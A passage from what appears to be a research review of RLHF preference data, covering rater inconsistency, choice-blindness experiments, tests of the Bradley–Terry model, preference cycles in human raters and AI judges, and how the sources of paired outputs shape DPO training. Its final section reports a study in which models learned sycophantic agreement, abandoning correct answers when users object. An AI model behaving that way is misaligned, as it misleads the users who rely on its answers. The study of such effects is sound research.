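The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the verdicts stricter but doesn't make them a better record of what people think. Most raters' scores also varied less within themes than random grouping would predict, which suggests that the scores depended on the content.

It is unclear how the 18.6% figure was calculated. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the inconsistent raters would reverse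 only about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Secretly swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment with pairwise choices, adapted from research on "choice blindness". In that research, experimenters show people a photograph of a face they rejected and ask why they chose it. In the first such study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps.

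Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of outputs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. After some of the choices, they saw a single output on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for their reasons. Four times per participant, this output was swapped for the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

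The swap took place after participants had chosen, so the experiment tested whether they would notice a false report of their choice, not whether they would choose the same output again. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were meaningless. Someone can prefer y for a good reason, forget its wording a moment later and accept y' as their own choice. They may also trust the website more than their memory, or not care enough to complain. Wu lists a test of repeat choices as future work.

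When people didn't object to the swap, their written reasons matched the output they had originally chosen in 69 cases, even though the page showed the other one. The reasons matched the swapped output in 42 cases and were too vague to match either in 71. Of the reasons specific enough to trace, 62% matched the original choice, which suggests that many participants had a reason for it. Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact numbers may be off.

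In 42 cases, people defended the output they had rejected. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", despite its claim that Lucifer was a planet. If people can explain a choice they never made, their explanation of a real choice is weak evidence of why they made it. This also applies to the justifications that raters give for their choices in datasets such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

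Some people may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs or faces. Pupils widened when the experimenters showed the wrong picture, whether or not the person reported the swap. The researchers call this conclusive evidence of unreported detection. Their samples were small, but other results also suggest that people detect swaps without reporting them. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time, but the detection rate afterwards was more than 50%. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end.

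Wu argues that it makes no difference to developers whether a rater misses a swap or notices it and says nothing, because they store only the label, which is wrong in both cases. But ordinary annotation platforms don't swap people's choices, so a rater who would miss a swap can still produce a correct label. The 91% figure is therefore not an error rate, and it shouldn't be used to set the noise level in experiments that corrupt labels on purpose, including Wu's own.

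In the same study, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This less prominent result may be better evidence of weak preferences. But some of the disagreement could arise because Wu asked which output was better, while the original raters had judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harm.

### The rater's state

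Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a label may record the rater's state as well as a judgement of the outputs. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters reward, for example by making them prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model, each state has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and the dataset reflects an average over the states raters were in when they labelled, much as pooled data average over different raters.

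More labels will average out the effects of the states if they push choices in random directions, but not if they push in one direction. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, and a fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the validating answer 0.12 higher than the other. With τ = 0.1, that difference multiplies the validating answer's odds under the best policy by about 3.3.

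These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in preference data, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from comparing outputs. The hypothesis has testable predictions, such as that raters will increasingly prefer validation as their exposure grows, but testing this prediction requires rater-level records that companies don't publish.

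### Whether a richer noise model is enough

A defender of the standard approach can accept much of this and reply that researchers need a better model of noise. They can already give each rater a separate reliability and each item a separate difficulty, and they could add terms for wording or order. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view.

For simple non-attitudes, the reply works well. If a share q of answers are coin flips and the rest favour y with probability p, the observed probability is

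(1 − q) · p + q/2.

Suppose a rater chooses between two outputs at random with probability q, and otherwise chooses output y with probability p. Christiano and colleagues used this error term in 2017, with q = 0.1. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, raters choose y 71% of the time instead of 80%. The preference looks weaker than it is, but the majority still favours the same output.

The reply runs into trouble when people without a preference don't answer at random. Suppose 70% of raters have a view about a pair, and 45% of them prefer the longer output. The other 30% have no view and pick the longer output 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. The longer output then wins

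0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 55.5%

of comparisons, although most people with a view prefer the shorter one. A noise model could include this habit, but the same labels would fit a population in which everyone has a slight and genuine preference for length.

Ghafouri and colleagues give two answers to the reply. The first is that inconsistency in PluriHarms goes towards more permissive judgements of harm, and that standard noise models handle such directional patterns badly. This is not very persuasive, because it relies on their measure of variation within themes, and because a noise model can include a directional term. Their better answer is that the four kinds of response call for different treatment. A developer should discard or downweight non-attitudes, repair the task that produces artefacts, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and train on genuine ones. A developer who fits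 all four with a single noise distribution can't tell from the model which of these to do.

Even repeated labels may not distinguish a weak preference from no preference. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is equally consistent with raters who favour one output with probability 0.8 on every pair and with raters who have completely firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. A third independent judgement would not help, because all three would agree 52% of the time in either case. Four judgements would all agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, but detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand pairs. Researchers would learn more by checking whether unstable answers cluster on particular kinds of content, or by changing the wording, than by counting repeats.

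### What the labels are supposed to measure

A noise model also needs a correct answer against which a rater's answer can count as an error. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgement. As an extension, it stands in for the judgement the system's designers would have made if they'd had time. As evidence, it helps the designers learn a fact or a community's opinion. As an exercise of authority, it helps decide how the system should behave, because the raters represent the people on whose behalf they are choosing.

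Each role gives "the true preference" a different meaning. The table shows what follows if 70% of raters choose y.

| Role of the label | What counts as the true preference | What the 70% means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | The designers' own choice | A prediction that the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | The correct answer | Support for y, if raters are usually right and err independently |
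| Evidence about opinion | The share of the community that prefers y | An estimate of that share, if the raters are representative |
| Authority | Whatever a legitimate procedure decides | A majority for y, which may settle the matter |

These roles also call for different ways of choosing and checking raters. A developer who wants an extension of their own judgement should hire people who agree with them and test them against answers the designers wrote. If the raters serve as an authority or as evidence about public opinion, the same tests would remove the people whose disagreement the developer needs to record. Low agreement between raters is a warning sign if the question has a factual answer, but it may be an accurate result if the public is divided.

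Coyne finds all three roles in published work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected raters who agreed with those preferences, which Coyne classes as extension. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which fits the evidence role better. Gordon and colleagues' 2022 work on "jury learning" lets a developer decide which groups determine a verdict and in what proportions, which treats raters as having authority. The papers that introduced DPO and IPO are compatible with any of the three roles, because they take the preference data as given.

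Many projects also mix the roles. OpenAI's instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, their own standards or their community's. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. Two people with identical opinions could choose different outputs because one reports their own view and the other guesses what the company wants.

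The rater's role also affects how much a non-attitude matters. A rater with no personal opinion can still extend the designers' judgement if they understand the guidelines. A rater who guesses provides no evidence about a fact, though enough informed raters can outweigh the guesses. When the labels are meant as evidence of public opinion, replacing non-attitudes with firm preferences would misrepresent a largely indifferent public. And if raters have authority, a preference they form during the task may be as legitimate as one they have held for years, just as jurors are expected to wait for the trial before reaching a verdict.

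## Whether human choices between model outputs fit a single score

If every output has a score and raters report it with logistic noise, then how often they choose A over B and B over C determines how often they choose A over C. Researchers can check this by asking raters about all three pairs, but few have. Most of the evidence comes from votes between whole language models or from AI systems acting as judges, so it is only indirect evidence about human raters.

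### A test on leaderboard votes

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of match results. Seven came from games such as chess, tennis and Go. The eighth, LLM Arena, contains about 1.5 million user votes from Chatbot Arena, each deciding a match between two of 129 language models.

Their likelihood-ratio test has five steps:

1. Swap the two players in each match with probability one half, so that any advantage from going first cancels out.
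2. Split the matches at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to compute two extra numbers, g₁ and g₂, for each match in the second half.
4. Fit two models to the second half. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that player i beats player j are θ_i − θ_j, where θ is a player's score. The larger model adds α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ to these log-odds and chooses the weights α₁ and α₂ to fit the data.
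5. Compute Λ, which is twice the amount by which the larger model reduces the total loss.

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the extra numbers do not help predict who wins, and Λ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It then exceeds 6 only about 5% of the time. Tang and colleagues raised such thresholds by a quarter to be cautious and still rejected the model on all eight datasets.

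In most of the datasets, the extra numbers were the two players' scores estimated from the first half. This is an odd choice, because the ordinary model can already reproduce any effect of the difference between those scores by adjusting θ, and their sum can't help once the order of the players is random. The very large values of Λ on some games may therefore reflect incomplete fitting rather than a failure of the formula, since the largest dataset had 426,000 players.

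On LLM Arena, the test with these numbers did not reject the model. Tang and colleagues then tried another pair, u_i·v_j and u_j·v_i, built from a rating that gives each player two numbers, u and v, and can represent cycles. This version does test the formula, and it rejected Bradley–Terry with a p-value of 0.001, which would remain significant after correcting for having tried two versions. The reported Λ of 73.1 would imply a far smaller p-value, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

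A third version used each player's running rating just before the match, because leaderboards choose match-ups partly based on earlier results. It rejected the model even more firmly, with Λ above 800. But running ratings also reflect changes over time, such as new kinds of users or prompts, so this rejection could mean the scores drifted.

### Why a false model can predict well

Tang and colleagues also compared how well different rating systems predicted each vote before that vote was included in the ratings. On LLM Arena, Elo, the chess system that keeps one score per player, had an average loss of 0.6607. A vector rating had a loss of 0.6611, and separate win rates for every pair of models had a loss of 0.6619. Always predicting 50% would give 0.6931. Elo had the lowest loss of the three, although the test had rejected the single-score model behind it.

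A system's loss combines the error that remains even with the best possible settings and the extra error from learning those settings from limited data. If the best single-score model is off by three percentage points on a pair that splits nearly evenly, this adds about 0.0018 to the average loss on that pair. Estimating that pair's win rate on its own, from n matches, adds about 1/(2n), so it does better only after about 280 matches. In sparse data, most pairs never get that many. The chess dataset had 185,000 players with about 125 games each, so most pairs of players never met.

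Simulations showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from win rates that had a consistent order but did not fit the Bradley–Terry model. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted well because it has few parameters to estimate, but with 100 players there were enough games per player for more flexible rating methods to benefit from their extra parameters.

Sparsity is only part of the explanation for LLM Arena. It puts the separate win rates at a disadvantage, because the 8,256 possible pairs average only about 180 votes each. But the vector rating had plenty of data, with about 23,000 votes per model, and even its best fit in hindsight was barely better than the best single-score fit. The Bradley–Terry model seems to be wrong on these votes, but only slightly.

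Preference datasets for training are much sparser, because most outputs appear in only one pair. A reward model, which gives each output a single score, could therefore predict choices better than more flexible models even if raters' choices weren't based on such scores.

### Whole models and single outputs

Chatbot Arena compares language models, and each model's win rate is an average over many prompts and users. A reward model instead scores a single output to a single prompt. The Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons between language models but not comparisons between individual outputs, or the reverse.

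Even if the formula holds exactly on every prompt, win rates averaged over prompts may not fit it when the models' scores differ from prompt to prompt, as in the earlier example of pooling two groups of raters.

Suppose that users choose A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time on half the prompts, and have exactly the reverse preferences on the other half. Preferences cycle strongly on every prompt, but every pair of models splits 50–50 overall, which fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. So neither the rejection on LLM Arena nor a good fit shows whether raters have scores for individual outputs.

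### Cycles in constructed data and AI judges

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the vector preference model, needed cyclic preferences to train it, so they built some from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The method produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. In one pattern, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The cycle arises because the criterion changes between pairs. On honesty alone, the order is C, A, B. A person answering "Which is better?" could switch criteria in the same way, but no one actually made the choices in these cycles.

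AI judges do produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from three language models to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

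Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions produced win rates among 20 models that contained no cycles. As in the example above, averaging removed the cycles that appeared on individual prompts.

Other judges fall between these two. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a large one. Newer, better judges are now available and may be more consistent.

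Such figures depend heavily on the unit counted. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% among AI judges of summaries, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Ten outputs for a prompt form 120 sets of three. If each set had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 70% of prompts would have at least one.

Some cycles should appear even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If the true rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84.5% for A over C, labeling each pair once produces a cycle 15% of the time. A cycle rate below the model's prediction can therefore count against it too. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight language models choosing between films were more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model predicted, with cycle rates of 3.8% to 12.7%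 rather than 16.1% to 19.9%.

A cycle in repeated choices may also come from switching between rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives this explanation for language models and treats one model's answers much like the pooled labels of several raters.

### Cycles in human choices

There is much less evidence from people than some confident claims suggest. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for cleaning preference data, states that human preferences are often intransitive, but it cites earlier work for this and gives no rate.

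Existing datasets rarely allow a test of whether human choices fit a single score. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences but tested only the AI judges for cycles. Most of the human preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher vote score. These labels can't form a cycle, because the preferred answer always has the higher score.

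MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with answers from six models, has too few human labels to test whether human choices fit a single score. *OSCAR* (2026) uses 1,689 human votes from it, but six answers form 15 pairs, so each pair on a prompt has only about 1.4 votes on average. The human study in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* had several people judge every pair it used, but it arranged the six answers to each prompt in a ring and compared only neighbours. No three answers were all compared with one another, so the only preference cycle that could appear was one through all six.

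The closest thing to a direct test is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which ten professional designers compared images from four generators. They worked in two groups of five on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. For every prompt, a designer compared all six pairs among four images. This produced 3,600 sets of comparisons containing 14,400 groups of three images, and Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in the released data.

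The absence of cycles is hard to take at face value, because there would have been almost 700 if designers had contradicted their own ranking on just 5% of comparisons, independently each time. The procedure seems to have encouraged consistency, since designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled". They also saw the same four images repeatedly in one sitting and could remember their earlier choices. The result shows that people can rank four designs consistently, but not that independent choices would be equally consistent.

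Zhu and colleagues found cycles when they took the majority choice of five designers on each pair. Depending on the criterion, 6% to 15% of prompts had a majority cycle, compared with 21.1% for random rankings. The pooled-rater view predicts consistent individuals and occasional group cycles, but five noisy rankings can also produce a majority cycle by chance.

I don't think the low rate of cycles rules out factions among the designers, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that it does. If three designers shared one ranking and two had the exact opposite, the majority would always follow the first ranking and no cycle would appear.

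Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses more than 50,000 decisive votes between pairs of chatbots. Participants compared the chatbots on four dimensions and chose an overall winner, and a single factor explained 65% of the variance in these five answers. This suggests that people form one general impression when comparing two chatbots. It doesn't show that each chatbot can be given a single score such that the differences between scores match people's impressions across pairs. Prolific plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons, which would measure how consistent their choices are, but detecting cycles would also require votes on all three pairs among three chatbots.

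*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such sets to check how consistent text annotators are. This would take less work than repeating every question, but it assumes that annotators apply the same criterion throughout. No published study appears to have asked people to repeatedly and independently judge every pair among three or more texts for one prompt, and then reported the cycles.

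### Why an apparent cycle can be noise

Psychologists have argued about a similar experiment for decades. In 1969, Tversky asked eight students to choose between five gambles, two at a time. Each student saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Some students' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individual preferences could be intransitive.

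*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argued that this conclusion was premature. It cites a 1985 reanalysis that used the correct statistical distribution and found only one of Tversky's violations significant. False cycles are especially common when someone is nearly indifferent. If a person has no preference among five options, the majority choice on each pair is random, and the chance of at least one cycle is 88%. More repetitions don't reduce this figure, because a small random majority still counts as a majority. Forcing people to choose when they would rather call a tie makes the problem worse.

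Their second objection applies even to cycles that aren't due to chance. They describe an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches beside a different place each day, so her three daily rankings match those of the three raters in the earlier majority cycle. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

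If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and the same inequality with the labels rearranged. For up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient. The academic's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% breaks the inequality with a total of 1.1, although their majority choices contain no cycle.

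The earlier example of a 70% cycle also gives 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it, whether the rankings come from different raters or from one rater at different times. A 60% cycle gives 0.8, so such a mixture could produce it.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 datasets that combined choices from many people. Twelve broke the inequalities, but only four did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. They reached a similar conclusion about data from individuals. The debate is not over, since a Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions and later work on specially designed gambles found modest but significant violations. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies the same kind of test to language models, but human raters' choices between texts still need to be tested this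 way.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive study would have the same raters compare every pair among several outputs to one prompt, more than once. The rounds would be days apart, with the left–right order randomised and other prompts in between, and raters would be able to record a tie.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes how to split preferences into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. For three outputs, one can measure the cyclic part by adding up the log-odds around the loop:

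L = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A).

The Bradley–Terry model requires L = 0, which is Luce's product rule written in logarithms. In the earlier example with rates of 80%, 80% and 70%, L is about 1.9.

The table shows the estimated number of labels a study would need for three chosen outputs, assuming independent labels, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the pattern.

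| What the study tries to show | True rates | Labels per pair | Total for three pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry fails | A over B 80%, B over C 80%, A over C 70% | 37 | 110 |
| Bradley–Terry fails | A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 90% | 640 | 1,920 |
| A majority cycle exists | 70% around the loop | 56 | 170 |
| A majority cycle exists | 60% around the loop | 240 | 710 |
| No mixture of consistent rankings fits | 70% around the loop | 390 | 1,170 |

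Large failures can be detected with few comparisons. The second row, the example with two groups of raters, requires many more, even though each group fits the model exactly. The last row is impractical for one person, who would have to compare the same three outputs more than a thousand times.

Spreading the labels over many prompts is more realistic. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each of ten pairs of answers for 50 prompts, or 12,500 labels. It sampled the pairs for a different purpose, but ten pairs are exactly enough to compare five answers with one another. If each prompt's pairs covered such a set of five, the same number of labels could be used to detect an average misfit of roughly three percentage points in the pooled choices.

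A study could test whether individual raters fit the Bradley–Terry model by checking whether their cycles repeat in the same direction. Suppose a rater judges A against B, B against C and C against A once in each round. Under the model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, because the two products in Luce's product rule are equal. If the same rater produces a cycle in two rounds, the directions should match half the time. A rater who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A would repeat the same direction more often. This test doesn't require estimating anyone's scores, and it still works if raters differ or if their scores change between rounds.

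If every set of three had the rates in the table's first row, about 2,200 labels would be enough. If only a fifth of the sets had those rates, and the rest followed the Bradley–Terry model with rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, the study would need about 36,000 labels, less than a third of the number of helpfulness comparisons Bai and colleagues collected. Raters' memory is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a rater who remembers the first round may repeat a cycle just to be consistent.

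## Whether it matters which models supply the two outputs

Nobody has run such a study, so developers don't know whether the choices they train on come from scores. If they do, and the network can express those scores, the selection of pairs affects how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns. If they don't, a different selection of pairs can produce a different model, even with unlimited labels.

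### The closest score model depends on the pairs

The theorem from Pukdee and colleagues explains why. For a single prompt, the average loss of a Bradley–Terry model equals a constant plus

Σ w(y, y') · KL( p*(y ≻ y') ‖ σ( r(y) − r(y') ) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of outputs and w(y, y') is the share of the dataset that compares y with y', whichever of them won. If some set of scores reproduces all the true probabilities, every KL term can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Under misfit, reducing one error increases another, and the weights determine which errors training accepts.

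Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset contains equal numbers of A–B and B–C pairs but no A–C pairs. The model fits both 70% rates exactly and, because odds multiply, predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those pairs would also be A–B and B–C.

The table shows what happens as A–C pairs become more common.

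| Number of A–C pairs, relative to each other pair | Predicted rate of A over C (true rate 30%) | Order of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5% | A, B, C |
| One tenth | 78% | A, B, C |
| Half | 60% | A, B, C |
| Equal | 50% | All tie |
| Double | 42% | C, B, A |

Omitting a different pair gives a different order. Without A–B pairs, the order is B, C, A, and without B–C pairs it is C, A, B. Doubling the A–C pairs is worse in one respect, because it gives the order C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities rather than one.

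Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest scores the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were near their target in both versions. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the altered version and 2.8 in the original.

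A misfit can also come from the model being trained. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Outputs D, E and F have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and writes the three outputs with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make D more likely without making E less likely. It starts by writing each a third of the time. If almost all the pairs compare D with F, DPO raises θ to account for D's wins. With τ = 1, the trained policy writes D 67% of the time and E, the best output, only 9%. The policy's average score falls from 2 to about 1.85. A language model is far more flexible, but it also has far fewer parameters than possible outputs.

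Cycles aren't necessary either. B beats both R and G in the earlier example, but if both outputs in each pair are drawn independently from μ, B gets the highest score only when G makes up less than about 22% of μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a more general result for IPO. For some sets of preferences with a consistent majority order, a developer could put the best output in any position except last by changing μ alone.

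They also give a condition under which IPO ranks the outputs correctly whatever μ is: whenever A ranks above B and B above C, raters choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. The example with B, R and G breaks this condition, because B beats G less often than R does. If one output beats every other, there is always some μ that puts it first. The proof uses a μ that favours better outputs, which is encouraging because a reasonably good model will tend to produce such a μ. But the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues shows that a very small change in μ can reverse an order.

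### When the source determines the label

In the earlier case of datasets built from a "good" and a "bad" source, nobody compares the outputs. One policy, π+, supplies every preferred output, and a baseline policy, π−, supplies every dispreferred one.

To see why the Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly when the two draws are independent, take one prompt and two outputs, y and y'. The chance of drawing y as the preferred output and y' as the dispreferred one is π+(y)·π−(y'). The chance of the opposite record is π+(y')·π−(y). Among the records that contain these two outputs, the share that mark y as preferred is therefore

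p(y ≻ y') = π+(y)·π−(y') / [ π+(y)·π−(y') + π+(y')·π−(y) ].

Let v(y) = π+(y)/π−(y). Dividing the top and bottom by π−(y)·π−(y') gives v(y)/(v(y) + v(y')), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score

r(y) = log( π+(y)/π−(y) ).

Suppose π+ produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and π− produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios π+/π− are 3, 1 and 0.2.

| Pair | Chance that the first is preferred | Chance that the second is preferred | Rate for the first |
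| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 75% |
| B and C | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 83.3% |
| A and C | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 93.75% |

The odds are 3, 5 and 15, and 3 × 5 = 15, as the formula requires. (The two sources write the same text 26% of the time, and those records carry no information.) These rates would be the same if every human preferred C.

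Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, derived the same score earlier, using Bayes' rule to work out which source wrote which output. They also derived the policy that training should produce. If π− is the reference policy, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

π−(y) · ( π+(y)/π−(y) )^(1/τ).

With τ = 1, this equals π+, so the policy learns to imitate the preferred source. With τ = 0.5, the example gives probabilities of about 85%, 14% and 1%, which exaggerate the difference between the sources. Stephan and colleagues used τ = 0.1 for their own language models, which exaggerates it much more. They confirmed the formulas in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and 100 million pairs.

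If the reference policy is a third model, replacing π− with π_ref at the front of the expression gives the best policy. The two sources then affect the trained policy only through the ratio of their probabilities. This suggests that a model could learn from two sources both worse than itself, provided they differ in a useful direction.

### Strong models against weak ones

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested this idea on language models. They started from a partly trained version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The usual recipe for Tülu 3 collects answers from large models and has GPT-4o choose between them, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers instead took every preferred answer from a model with 3 billion parameters and every dispreferred answer from one with 1.5 billion. On average over 11 benchmarks, the resulting model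 matched one trained with the usual recipe, although the 3-billion-parameter model was no better than the model they were training.

In a pilot experiment on a different 8-billion-parameter model, training it to imitate the preferred answers, which were weak, lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5. In another test, training the model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model improved it by 0.4 points, while training with the labels swapped made it 0.7 points worse. These gains are small, but the effect of swapping the labels is good evidence that the difference between the sources caused them.

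In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. After training, it wrote 81 per answer, though a rater with that preference would be unlikely to want so many. Answers with three headings never appeared on the dispreferred side, so the ratio π+/π− had no upper limit, and neither did the reward for adding headings.

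*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes a use of this method. Training the Olmo model to imitate answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had stopped helping and even made it worse, but the same answers became useful again when they were paired with much poorer ones.

The two sources can differ in many ways besides quality, and the score log(π+/π−) reflects all of these differences. Suppose π+ gives correct answers 70% of the time and π− 50%, while π+ uses bullet points 80% of the time and π− 30%. If correctness and bullet points are independent within each source, being correct multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by 2.3, and having bullet points multiplies them by 9.3. In the resulting dataset, a wrong answer with bullet points beats a correct one without them 80% of the time.

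Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove a simple version of this. If a feature appears in a share p₊ of preferred outputs and p₋ of dispreferred ones, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|.

More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. When the answers came from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs. The figure was 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and used an AI judge. For one pair of models answering mathematics questions, a classifier given only the formatting perfectly separated preferred from dispreferred answers.

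They also found much worse results than Geng and colleagues did. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on average from the judged dataset and lost 0.1 from datasets with a single pair of sources. During training, models learned to predict the single-source labels very well without getting better at the tasks, which fits the idea that they had learned style. But the datasets differ in both the number of sources and how they were labelled, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from having only two sources.

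To separate the two, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge. Three of the four models they trained improved 0.4 to 1.2 points more than with single pairs, and the fourth did slightly worse. This modestly supports using more sources. However, they also chose the preferred answer by benchmark results instead of model size, and some of those benchmarks were part of the final evaluation, so variety may not explain the whole gain. It is still unclear why Geng and colleagues got good results from only two sources. The two groups trained different models on different prompts.

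A trait can pass from the source models to the trained model even if it isn't visible in the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In about half of the DPO pairs, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller.

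Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Yet very few of the pairs showed a user objecting. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of dispreferred ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't help.

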